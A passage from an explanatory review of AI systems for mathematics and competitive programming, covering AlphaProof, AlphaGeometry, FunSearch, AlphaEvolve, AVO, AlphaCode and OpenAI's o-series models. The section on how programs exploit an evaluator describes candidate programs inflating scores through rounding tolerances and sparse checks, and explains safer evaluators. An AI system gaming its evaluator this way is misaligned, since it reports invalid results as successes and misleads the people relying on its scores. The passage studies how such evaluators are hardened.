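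AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 doesn't look like a human one either. According to the Lemmata post, it proves no general properties of the function in the problem and instead works through a very long list of cases. The solution to Problem 2 does contain the key idea, which is to consider remainders on division by *ab* + 1. But as Floris van Doorn observed in the Lean discussion, it opens with a pointless induction on the number 12 and completes the entire proof in the base case. The training reward favours shorter proofs, but a search stops at the first proof it finds and doesn't simplify it.

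The benchmark results may not exactly describe the system that competed, because the contest version dates from July 2024 and its training was similar but not identical to the method in the paper. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a reader asked why one of the paper's charts marks Problem 2 of 2024 as unsolved when the paper also prints AlphaProof's proof of it. The difference between versions could explain this.

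### What came from Gemini

Kim Morrison, another participant in the 2024 discussion, took the strange style of the proofs as a sign that AlphaProof was more like AlphaZero playing against Lean than like Gemini reading human proofs. The paper's description of the system supports this.

| Job | Model | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Translating practice problems | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Fine-tuned on translations into Lean |
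| Writing variants of a hard problem | Gemini | Examples in the prompt |
| Guessing answers | Public Gemini 1.5 Pro | Examples in the prompt, access to Python |
| Choosing tactics and estimating remaining steps | 3-billion-parameter proof network | Pre-trained on code and mathematics, then trained on Mathlib and by reinforcement learning in Lean |

The first three jobs use a foundation model, and two of them use it without changing its weights. The proof network is separate from Gemini. The team pre-trained this network on mathematics and code in other languages, then trained it only for Lean, and it produced the tactics in the final proofs. The team also adapted Lean itself by adding about 100 elementary theorems and some new tactics. They compiled frequently used tactics to C code, which made some of them run six times faster.

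Gemini nevertheless contributed a great deal, because its translations supplied nearly all the problems the proof network learned from. Without them, the network would have had about 3,500 statements to train on instead of 80 million. Hubert and colleagues don't report a training run on the smaller set, so their results can't show how good a prover the same method would have produced without a foundation model.

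## AlphaGeometry and the division of work between a symbolic engine and a language model

In AlphaGeometry, the language model only suggests extra points for the symbolic engine to work with. The system allows a more direct test of what a language model contributes, because other researchers have since replaced the model with hand-written rules, or even random guesses, and counted how many problems they could still solve.

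### The engine and its limits

The symbolic engine combines two kinds of reasoning. A deductive database applies rules such as "if two triangles have three pairs of equal sides, their matching angles are equal", and a second part does algebra with angles, ratios and distances. Suppose four segments have lengths *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the engine has established that *a*:*b* = *b*:*c* and *d*:*c* = *a*:*d*. Then *b*² and *d*² both equal *ac*, so *b* = *d*. The engine derives such facts by taking logarithms, which turn equal ratios into linear equations, and solving the equations together.

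The symbolic engine's two parts take turns, each working from the other's latest results, until neither produces anything new. This takes a few seconds to a few minutes. If the goal is still unproved, more time won't help, because the engine only relates points already in the figure. Many olympiad proofs depend on an extra point, and there are infinitely many to choose from.

### One problem from start to finish

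In Trinh and colleagues' simplest example, triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine deduces what it can from AB = AC and stops without reaching the goal. The language model then proposes adding the point D, the midpoint of BC.

The engine can now also use the facts that BD = DC and that D lies on the line BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, because AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD. Their angles at B and C are therefore equal, and since D lies on BC, these are also the original triangle's angles at B and C.

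Harder problems need several rounds of suggestions. AlphaGeometry's proof of Problem 3 from the 2015 IMO adds three points to the figure. AlphaGeometry finds these points with a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial solutions after each round. It keeps 512, samples 32 suggestions for each and continues for up to 16 rounds, so the engine may have to examine more than 200,000 versions of one figure.

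### Making problems out of random figures

Very few geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can check, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own training data by working backwards. Suppose a program happens to draw a triangle with AB = AC and the midpoint D of BC. The engine deduces everything it can about the figure, including that the angles at B and C are equal. The program then traces the proof of that fact back to the parts of the figure it used. The proof uses D, but the fact involves only A, B and C, so the program moves D from the problem statement into the proof. This produces a problem whose solution requires an extra point, without anyone having to think of adding it.

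The team sampled nearly a billion random sets of premises. After three days on 100,000 processors, they had 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, and 9 million of the proofs added at least one point. None of the olympiad test problems appeared among the theorems.

The language model started from random weights and was trained first on all 100 million proofs generated by the symbolic engine, then on the 9 million with added points. Unlike a foundation model, it had no other training data. It has 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 757 tokens.

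### What each part adds

The main test set, IMO-AG-30, contains 30 IMO problems from 2000 to 2022 that AlphaGeometry's formal language can express. People translated them by hand. On average, silver medallists solved 22.9 of these problems and gold medallists 25.9. Comparing these averages with a program's score is rough, because a contestant with 4 points out of 7 counts as solving 0.57 of a problem, while a program gets either full credit or none.

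| Configuration tested by Trinh and colleagues | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Deductive database alone | 7 |
| Full engine, with algebra | 14 |
| Full engine, with points suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, with hand-written heuristics for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on the 9 million proofs with added points | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

With the language model, the engine solved 25 problems, 11 more than it solved alone and 7 more than it solved with hand-written heuristics. The heuristics ran on 250 parallel workers for 1.5 hours to match AlphaGeometry's computing power. The model chose better points to add after it also trained on proofs that needed no added points, probably because it learned from them what the engine can deduce without help. GPT-4 solved no problems when it had to write whole proofs without the engine.

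### What AlphaGeometry 2 changed

The first version's formal language could express 66% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Chervonyi and colleagues raised this to 88% by adding moving points and equations between sums of angles or lengths. They also rewrote the engine, cutting its time on a set of 25 problems from about 20 minutes to under 4 seconds. The new engine can handle two names for the same point, which allows a common proof technique. To prove that lines *a* and *b* meet on a circle, one can take the point where *a* crosses the circle, show that it lies on *b*, and conclude that it is the meeting point.

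AlphaGeometry 2 uses a larger training set of about 300 million theorems, half of them with added points. It also runs several differently configured searches at once and shares proven facts between them.

Chervonyi and colleagues trained Gemini-based models from scratch and also fine-tuned a Gemini model that already had mathematical training. The fine-tuned model did no better than one of the same size trained from scratch, but the two suggested somewhat different points and together solved more problems than either did alone.

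AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems in a set covering every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, compared with 27 for the first version and 40.9 for the average gold medallist. Its symbolic engine solved 16 alone. The other 26 required the language model to suggest extra points for the diagram. Without tree search, the model's most likely answer solved only 2 of those 26, and sampling 32 varied answers solved 9, so most of these solutions also depended on the search.

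### Solvers without a language model

Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in the 1970s, avoids the need for extra points. It gives every point coordinates, turns the assumptions and the goal into polynomial equations, and checks algebraically whether the goal follows. Trinh and colleagues reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems, with up to 48 hours allowed for each. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 15 on a laptop, 14 of them within five seconds each, even though the software used couldn't express four of the problems. Running Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine solved 21. The paper calls this combination classic, but the engine's algebra, which had doubled the engine's score from 7 to 14, was AlphaGeometry's own contribution.

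In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) kept the loop of adding points and rerunning an engine but removed the neural network. Their solver, HAGeo, measures an accurate diagram to find points with special properties, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle. It adds a random selection of these points and tries again, up to 4,096 times. The team also tested a version that adds points completely at random.

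| Solver | Source of new points | Hardware and time limit | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine | None | Laptop, 5 minutes per problem | 21 |
| Random points with HAGeo's engine | Chance | 64 CPU cores, 1.5 hours | 25 |
| HAGeo | Geometric heuristics and chance | 64 CPU cores, 1.5 hours | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry | Language model trained from scratch | 4 GPU workers and a shared pool of 10,000 CPU workers, 16 rounds | 25 |
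| AlphaGeometry 2 | Several Gemini-based models | TPUs, no time limit reported | 30 |

Duan and colleagues found that AlphaGeometry's published proof of Problem 1 from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad assumes without justification that three points lie on a line, so its score may be 24 rather than the reported 25. The language model only proposes points, so the mistake would have come from the symbolic engine.

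Random points did as well as a trained model, but the two were used with different engines. HAGeo's engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can handle two names for one point. Duan and colleagues didn't test AlphaGeometry's language model with their own engine, so their results don't show what the model would have added. AlphaGeometry 2 allows a rough comparison because its engine has similar improvements. With the first version's simpler search, it solved 28 of the 30 problems, the same number as HAGeo. The full version solved all 30, so this test set can't measure any larger lead over HAGeo.

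Duan and colleagues also assembled 409 olympiad-level problems that are harder on average. With 2,048 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 263 and placing points at random solved 204, while AlphaGeometry solved 177. However, they reduced the number of partial solutions AlphaGeometry keeps from 512 to 16 to fit it on the same machine, and this probably lowered its score.

HAGeo also solved the geometry problem from the 2024 IMO in under 20 seconds, about as long as AlphaGeometry 2 took. The points AlphaGeometry 2 earned on this problem, which counted toward its joint score with AlphaProof, are therefore poor evidence about language models.

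The language model's measured contribution depends on the alternative. With it, AlphaGeometry solved 11 more problems than with no added points and 7 more than with the older heuristics, but a solver using random points and a better engine matched that result. Every solver in the table except Wu's method still relies on a deduction engine to turn its points into proofs.

### Does learning remove hand-design?

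Trinh and colleagues argue that the learned model matters because hand-written heuristics capture only the experience that experts can express as rules, whereas AlphaGeometry learned to add points without any human examples. In principle, the same method could work in other branches of mathematics, where the key step is often to introduce a new object, but HAGeo's rule about midpoints on circles would not help there.

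This is a good argument for the method, although choosing points at random needs no expert rules either. Learning replaced the rules for choosing points, but people still have to design most of the system by hand. The method requires a formal language for the subject, a way to generate random problems, a symbolic engine to supply the training data and carry out the deductions, and a procedure for tracing proofs back. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that building these takes deep expertise, and that combinatorics in particular lacks good formal foundations.

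A general-purpose language model can do without the specialized training, but it still needs a symbolic engine. In *Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) connected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its weights unchanged, to a new engine with fewer than 200 rules. The combined system solved 21 of the 30 problems with a nominal limit of ten minutes each. GPT-4 had solved 15 with AlphaGeometry's engine, but the two engines differ too much to credit the whole gain to the model.

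Xu and colleagues' other tests show more clearly what each part contributes. On three sets of mostly easier problems, Claude alone averaged 70.5%, the system without Claude's suggested steps averaged 71.5%, and the full system averaged 90.8%. Claude still translated the problems in the version without its suggestions, so the 71.5% does not measure the engine alone.

*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system built on a language model and trained on only 13,000 examples. It solved 44 of the 50 problems, two more than AlphaGeometry 2, which was trained on 300 million examples.

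The specialized geometry language may also become unnecessary. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combined general language models with algebra software and worked directly in Lean. Lean's library had been too limited for AlphaProof to attempt most olympiad geometry. The system proved 43 geometry problems from past IMOs and the one from the 2026 IMO. In 14 cases, it first showed that its own translation of the problem was false, and experts had to correct the statement before it could find a proof.

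## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which search over programs

Unlike AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which look for proofs, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve look for programs. When the user wants something else, such as a large collection of points or a tight packing of circles, these systems look for a program that builds or finds it.

### Why search for a program

The cap set problem asks for the largest collection of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three lists clash. Three lists clash if their digits at each position are all the same or all different. The problem gets much harder as the lists get longer, and mathematicians know the largest possible size only for lists of up to *n* = 6 digits. For *n* = 8 there are 6,561 lists, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that there are around 3^1,600 collections to search.

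A search that adds or removes one list at a time often gets stuck. In the earlier three-digit example, adding any other list to the first collection of eight causes a clash, and the final collection of nine shares only three lists with those eight. To get from one to the other, the search would have to remove five lists and add six, and its score would drop before it rose. FunSearch can make the same change by rewriting one line of the priority function.

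Programs also describe regular objects compactly. For a problem related to cap sets, FunSearch found a set of 237,984 lists of 24 digits, and the program that generates it is only a few lines long. Hardly any sets of that size have such a short description, so a search through short programs skips nearly all the irregular ones. This helps only if the good solutions are regular, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe they are for most problems people care about.

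People can also learn from a program by reading it, and part of the progress came from mathematicians doing so. In the related problem, the team noticed that one program treated four groups of three positions symmetrically. They restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, which made much larger cases feasible and led to better results. The search can be unreliable. Only 4 of 140 runs found the record collection of 512 lists for *n* = 8.

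Program search is at a disadvantage when candidates are very quick to check, because a conventional search can test a huge number of them in the time a language model takes to write one program. AlphaEvolve often avoids this problem by evolving programs that themselves search. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, so a single call to the language model can start a search through millions of candidates. Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that build an object directly suit symmetric solutions, while search programs suit irregular ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that the evolved search programs are hard to interpret, although mathematicians can still study the objects these programs find.

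### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Suppose a user wants to place five non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

The user first writes an evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. Here it checks that the circles stay inside the square and don't overlap, then adds up their radii. The user also supplies a working program and uses special comments to mark the parts AlphaEvolve may change. This program can be crude. For example, it might place the circles on a 3 × 3 grid with a radius of 1/6 each, for a score of 0.833. The prompt includes a plain-language description of the problem, which *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) lists among the user's inputs.

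AlphaEvolve samples a parent program from its database, along with some others for inspiration. It prompts a language model to improve the parent, showing it all of these programs with their scores. The prompt can also include equations, code or whole papers. To get more varied replies, AlphaEvolve can randomly change the wording of the prompt or use instructions that the language model wrote. It evolves these instructions in a separate database.

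The language model replies with one or more edits, each containing a passage from the parent program and its replacement. A plausible edit here would replace the grid with four circles of radius 0.25, one in each corner, and put the fifth in the gap between them. The centre of the square is 0.354 from the centre of each corner circle, so the fifth circle can have a radius of 0.104.

AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluator, which returns a score of 1.104. For harder problems, the user can set up a series of increasingly difficult tests, so that bad programs fail early and waste little computing time. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity. AlphaEvolve then adds the new program and its scores to the database, where later cycles can select it as a parent.

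In pseudocode, the whole loop is:

```
store the starting program and its scores
until the budget runs out:
    choose a parent and some inspirations
    write a prompt from them and their scores
    ask the language model for an edit
    child = parent with the edit applied
    run the evaluator on child
    if child is valid, store it with its scores
return the best program found
```

In practice, many of these cycles run at the same time, so a slow evaluation doesn't hold up the others.

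### Islands and MAP-Elites

If the harness always chose the highest-scoring program as the parent, the search could get stuck on a design that small edits can't improve. A lower-scoring program might use a better approach that needs a few more edits before it raises the score.

FunSearch divides its database into islands, separate populations of programs that evolve independently. Every four hours, it deletes all the programs on the worse half of the islands and restarts each of these islands with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. A promising idea therefore has at least a few hours to develop before it has to compete with the best programs on other islands.

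To build a prompt, FunSearch picks an island at random and takes two programs from it. It groups the island's programs by their scores on the test inputs and chooses group $i$, with overall score $s_i$, with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If two groups have scores of 8 and 9, FunSearch picks the better one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.25. The temperature falls as the island gains programs, then jumps back to its starting value, so the search alternates between trying varied programs and concentrating on the best. Within a group, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

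The prompt presents the worse of the two programs as version 0, the better one as version 1, and then an empty version 2 for the language model to complete. The natural continuation is a version that improves on both.

AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from islands and MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs by their traits and keeps the best of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of these traits. In a grid with length along one side and complexity along the other, a short, simple program competes only with others in its own cell, so it can survive even if a long, complicated one scores higher. This keeps several different kinds of program available as parents.

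### How programs exploit an evaluator

Computers round most decimal numbers, so an evaluator that allows no overlap may reject two circles that only touch. Users therefore tend to allow a small tolerance. Suppose the evaluator for the five circles accepts overlaps of up to 0.01 and lets circles stick out of the square by the same amount. A program can then add 0.005 to every radius. Circles that touched before now overlap by exactly 0.01, the packing passes, and its score rises from 1.104 to 1.129. AlphaEvolve stores this invalid packing as its best result and builds on it.

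The search can produce a program that cheats even if the language model isn't trying to, because making the circles slightly bigger is an obvious edit and the harness keeps whatever scores well.

With *n* circles and a tolerance of ε, this trick adds *n*ε/2 to the score. For 20 circles, a tolerance of 0.0002 would add 0.002, which is more than the real improvement Novikov and colleagues report for a packing problem of this type, where AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum of radii from 2.6340 to 2.6358. A safer evaluator would subtract ε from every radius before adding, so that every packing it accepts is valid at the reduced size.

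*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes similar exploits in real runs and calls them a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems required a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, and programs exploited evaluators that checked only a limited number of points. Other programs exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models.

When Novikov and colleagues searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, an algorithm that was only approximately correct could have looked like a success. To prevent this, their evaluator rounded each algorithm's coefficients to whole or half numbers before checking that the algorithm gave exactly the right product.

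### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

The table is based mainly on the comparison by Novikov and colleagues.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Codey, a small, fast coding model; larger models brought no benefit | Gemini 2.0 Flash for quantity and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ideas |
| Code it can change | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
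| Model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Objectives | One score | One or several scores |
| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors or specialized chips |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, instructions and background material |

Having several objectives can help even if the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, which gives the language model more varied examples.

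The better language model may not be the only reason the number of samples dropped from millions to thousands, since everything else in the table changed too. A single AlphaEvolve sample can also involve far more computing. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on one evaluation, so a thousand samples could take 100,000 hours. A million FunSearch samples at the maximum of 20 minutes each would take about 333,000 hours. In this example, using about a thousandth as many samples reduces the computing time for evaluation only by a factor of three.

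### A coding agent in place of the single edit

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the language model never chooses which programs it sees, and it can't test an edit before submitting it. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) removes both limits. The system, developed at NVIDIA, replaces the single edit with a coding agent, a language model that can use tools and work through many steps by itself. The agent reads earlier programs and technical manuals, writes code, runs the evaluator, investigates failures and tries again. A change becomes a new version only if it gives correct results and is at least as fast as the best version so far. If the agent gets stuck, a supervising mechanism reviews the whole run and suggests new directions.

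The team tested it on attention, one of the main operations in modern language models, which engineers have spent years speeding up on graphics processors. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for seven days without human help, exploring more than 500 ideas and producing 40 versions. The final program was up to 3.5% faster than the one in NVIDIA's cuDNN library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading open-source program. On some of the shorter inputs, the difference was too small to measure reliably.

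In one change, the agent reallocated registers, the processor's fastest storage. It found that one group of threads was running out of registers while another had spare ones, so it moved some to the first group. This made one type of attention 2.1% faster.

Chen and colleagues gave the agent the source code of FlashAttention-4, so it improved on expert work that it could read. Its gains also depended heavily on how good the existing program was. For GatedDeltaNet, a newer type of attention, the agent's program was up to 4.1 times as fast as the existing one, probably because engineers had put less work into optimizing the existing program.

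Chen and colleagues also compared the agent with three evolutionary systems, giving each the same amount of time and hardware. The agent's results were about 31% better than the strongest system's. However, the agent may have had an advantage, because it could have used the language model more in the same amount of time.

Chen and colleagues used the same agent for general software work and didn't modify it for this task. They gave it only the reference material and the evaluator, so AVO's harness is less specialized than AlphaEvolve's, but the system still needs a score.

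### Engineering results reported by Google

The figures below come from the company or its customers. The 2025 figures are from the AlphaEvolve white paper and Novikov and colleagues' announcement, and the 2026 figures are from an update Novikov and colleagues published that May.

| Year | Use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average |
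| 2025 | Matrix multiplication in Gemini's training | 23% faster on average, cutting total training time by 1% |
| 2025 | FlashAttention on graphics processors | 32% faster |
| 2026 | Google's Spanner database | 20% less writing of data beyond what users request |
| 2026 | DeepConsensus, which corrects DNA sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| 2026 | Neural network for planning power flow in electricity grids | Finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
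| 2026 | Circuits for molecular simulation on a quantum processor | Error ten times lower than with earlier circuits |
| 2026 | Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 km a year |
| 2026 | Training one of Klarna's largest models | Twice as fast |

The data centre result has the best support. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula that ranks the machines available for each job. The formula adds the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, the share of its free memory, and the ratio of each share to the other, then makes the total negative. If a job would use half of a machine's free processing power and half of its free memory, the machine scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would use half the processing power but only a tenth of the memory, the machine scores −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The formula therefore gives a lower rank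 to placements that would leave a machine with plenty of memory but no processing power to use it.

Google tested the formula on recent workloads it had not used in the search, and measurements after deployment agreed with the simulation. The formula can't assign a job to an unsuitable machine because the scheduler filters those out first.

Some of the other claims are weaker. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's chips, but the white paper acknowledges that standard design software independently made the same improvement. The white paper also says AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training replaced several months of engineering with days of automated experiments, while the announcement says it replaced weeks of engineering. The 2026 update gives little detail about how Google or its customers measured their results, so it's hard to judge how good the earlier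 solutions were.

In *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, Beyer (2026) announced in July that all Google Cloud customers could use AlphaEvolve.

### The need for a cheap automatic score

Because both systems score thousands or millions of candidates, the automatic scoring has to take little computation. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, the score should also show how much better one candidate is than another. FunSearch is a poor fit for proving theorems because a proof attempt usually either succeeds or fails, with no partial score to guide the search.

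Users can sometimes improve a search by choosing a different score. One problem in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. The obvious score, the number of cylinders that touch, gives no credit for near misses. A score based on the distances between the cylinders does, and it led to a faster, more successful search.

AlphaEvolve can use slower evaluations than FunSearch, but it can't use experiments that people must carry out by hand. A language model could evaluate ideas instead, although Novikov and colleagues hadn't optimized AlphaEvolve for this, and programs can score well by exploiting an unreliable evaluator's errors.

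Defining the score can also take a lot of human work. The mathematical problems usually took no more than a few hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who spent many months discovering unstated constraints and adjusting the scoring until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. Hints can also affect the results. In one experiment on a problem in finite geometry, AlphaEvolve found only weak constructions until the researchers told it that a much better one was possible, without saying how to build it.

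Google's May 2026 update says AlphaEvolve is becoming a "versatile, general-purpose system", while Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* calls it a "specialized AI coding agent" for finding algorithms, mathematical search and optimization. The two descriptions are compatible because AlphaEvolve works in many fields but does only one kind of task, improving programs that a computer can score.

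## Competitive programming from AlphaCode to general reasoning models

Programming contests also score programs automatically, but many people attempt the same problems under the same rules, so their results can be used to rank a system against people. AlphaEvolve's results on open problems don't allow that comparison. In a little over four years, language models have gone from the middle of the field in ordinary online contests to first place against the world's best competitors.

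### Ratings and percentiles

Much of this research uses Codeforces, a website that holds weekly programming contests. When Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode there, the site had more than 500,000 active users, and its contests drew tens of thousands of them. Few other skills have been measured in such a large and finely graded human sample. The IMO, for example, only allows comparison with about 600 of the best school students. Every Codeforces contest has new problems, so contestants can't look up the answers, and hidden tests check whether each program is correct and fast enough.

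Codeforces gives contestants a rating similar to an Elo rating. If two contestants have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that A finishes ahead of B is about

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

so someone rated 400 points below a rival finishes ahead about one time in eleven. To rate a system that never entered officially, researchers work out where it would have placed in past contests and find the rating that best fits those placings.

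A percentile is the share of a group that a contestant outperforms, and it can change a lot with the choice of group. AlphaCode finished ahead of about 46% of entrants in the average contest, but its estimated rating was higher than that of 72% of users who had competed in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suspect that stronger contestants enter more often, which would make the field in a typical contest stronger than the list of active users. Both groups consist of people who chose to take up competitive programming, so even contestants at a low percentile can usually program already.

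### How AlphaCode chooses ten programs

AlphaCode's language models, the largest with 41 billion parameters, were first trained on 715 gigabytes of public code. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 13,328 contest problems and programs people had submitted as solutions, more than half of them incorrect. Each example labels its program as correct or incorrect, so the models can learn from the incorrect ones too. In a contest, the prompt always includes the label for a correct program. Li and colleagues also changed the training objective so that a model can concentrate on the kinds of solution it already gives high probability, instead of learning to imitate every human solution as in ordinary training, because one correct program is enough to score.

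For each new problem, AlphaCode generates up to a million programs. To keep them varied, it writes half in Python and half in C++ and puts a random difficulty rating and random topic tags in the prompt. It then runs every program on the example tests in the problem statement. About 99% fail, and for roughly one problem in ten, none pass. On most problems, thousands of programs pass, but many of them are wrong.

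One problem in the AlphaCode paper shows how a wrong program can pass the example tests. It gives two strings, *s* and *t*, and asks whether someone typing *s* could end up with *t* by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. Each Backspace also deletes the letter typed before it, if there is one. A program that only checks whether *s* ends with *t* gets all four examples in the problem statement right. But it would wrongly answer no when *s* is "abc" and *t* is "a", because typing "ab" and then pressing Backspace instead of "c" leaves "a".

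Clustering helps with this. A separate model writes additional test inputs, and the system groups programs that give identical outputs on all of them. If one of the inputs tests whether "abc" can become "a", the flawed program outputs no and a correct one outputs yes, so they go into different clusters. The system doesn't need the right answer to do this, because it only compares the programs with one another. It then submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. Li and colleagues suggest that this order works because correct programs tend to behave alike, while wrong ones fail in many different ways.

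On a set of unseen problems, AlphaCode's 41-billion-parameter model solved 16.9% when it chose its ten submissions from 1,000 samples per problem and 31.8% when it chose them from a million. Clustering raised the second score to 34.2%. Without the example tests to filter them, extra samples hardly helped, since ten random picks from a million are no better than ten from a thousand. The system solved many more problems when it could submit every sample, so it often generated a correct program but didn't select it.

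### AlphaCode's standing

Li and colleagues simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. Codeforces' judging system checked the programs. AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% on average, with estimated ranks from the top 20.9% in its best contest to the top 73.9% in its worst. Its estimated rating was 1238.

The ranking also depends on hardware, because Codeforces penalizes slow submissions and more chips would generate the samples faster. AlphaCode would have ranked in the top 48.4% with the smallest time penalty, but only in the top 77.2% with the largest. Lifting the limit of ten submissions made less difference. AlphaCode then reached the top 48.8%, but it averaged 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved instead of 2.4.

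### A better model in a similar harness

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode built on Gemini Pro. The team fine-tuned the model on about 15,000 contest problems and 30 million human-written programs, then briefly on a smaller, higher-quality set. They produced several versions of the model to get more varied programs.

AlphaCode 2 kept most of the original procedure. It still generates up to a million programs, now all in C++, discards the roughly 95% that fail the example tests or don't compile, and clusters the rest. It adds a second fine-tuned Gemini Pro model that estimates how likely each program is to be correct. The system keeps the ten largest clusters and submits the program with the highest estimate from each.

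AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 contests, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. Google DeepMind put AlphaCode 2 at the 85th percentile of entrants and AlphaCode at the 46th. AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples per problem to match AlphaCode's performance with a million.

Most of this gain probably came from the better underlying model and its training data, because the harness changed little. The scoring model must also have contributed something, but the report has no experiment that separates their effects. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the system was too expensive to run at scale and depended heavily on filtering out bad programs. AlphaCode 2 started from a foundation model, but the versions that competed were specialized through fine-tuning.

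### OpenAI's comparison of o1, o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examines whether a system needs a hand-designed strategy for choosing its submissions. It compares three reasoning models, which are language models trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The first, o1, is a general model. The second, o1-ioi, is o1 with further training on programming and a strategy for choosing submissions at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school students. The third, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning than o1 but has no hand-designed contest strategy.

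OpenAI estimated the models' Codeforces ratings using recent contests from the site's top division, allowing ten submissions per problem. The table includes GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, and o1-preview, an earlier version of o1.

| System | Selection | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None reported | 808 | 11 |
| o1-preview | None reported | 1258 | 62 |
| o1 | None reported | 1673 | 89 |
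| o1-ioi | None | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi | Example tests only | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi | Full hand-designed strategy | 2214 | 98 |
| o3 | Learned ranking | 2724 | 99.8 |

Extra training on programming added 134 points to o1's rating. Discarding programs that failed the example tests, which was the simplest step in the strategy, added 285, and the rest of the strategy added 122.

Percentiles from different years are hard to compare. AlphaCode's rating is only 20 points below o1-preview's, yet Li and colleagues put AlphaCode at the 72nd percentile, while OpenAI puts o1-preview at the 62nd. The mix of users may have changed, or the two teams may have defined the comparison group differently.

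The IOI awards partial credit for subtasks, which are easier versions of a problem, so o1-ioi worked on each subtask separately. It generated 10,000 programs for each and clustered them by their outputs on 256 test inputs that the model had written. It then ranked the clusters using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. The team had tuned these penalties on earlier olympiads. The system went through the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest. Once it had solved an easy subtask, it could check programs for harder subtasks against the accepted solution and discard those that disagreed.

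At the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi competed live under the contestants' rules, with ten hours for six problems and at most 50 submissions per problem. It submitted its programs through a portal hosted by a member of the IOI's technical committee. The maximum score was 600 points.

| System | Submissions allowed per problem | Selection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | Random (average) | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-designed strategy | 213 |
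| o1-ioi | 10,000 | None | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Samples that used the most computation | 395.64 |

With 10,000 submissions, o1-ioi just passed the gold medal threshold of about 360 points, so the model had written good enough programs but the strategy could not identify them within 50 attempts. The higher score isn't comparable with a contestant's, because it relied on the official hidden tests to select programs. Under the real limit of 50 submissions, o1-ioi finished at the 49th percentile. The same system was at the 98th percentile on Codeforces, which shows how much stronger the olympiad's field is.

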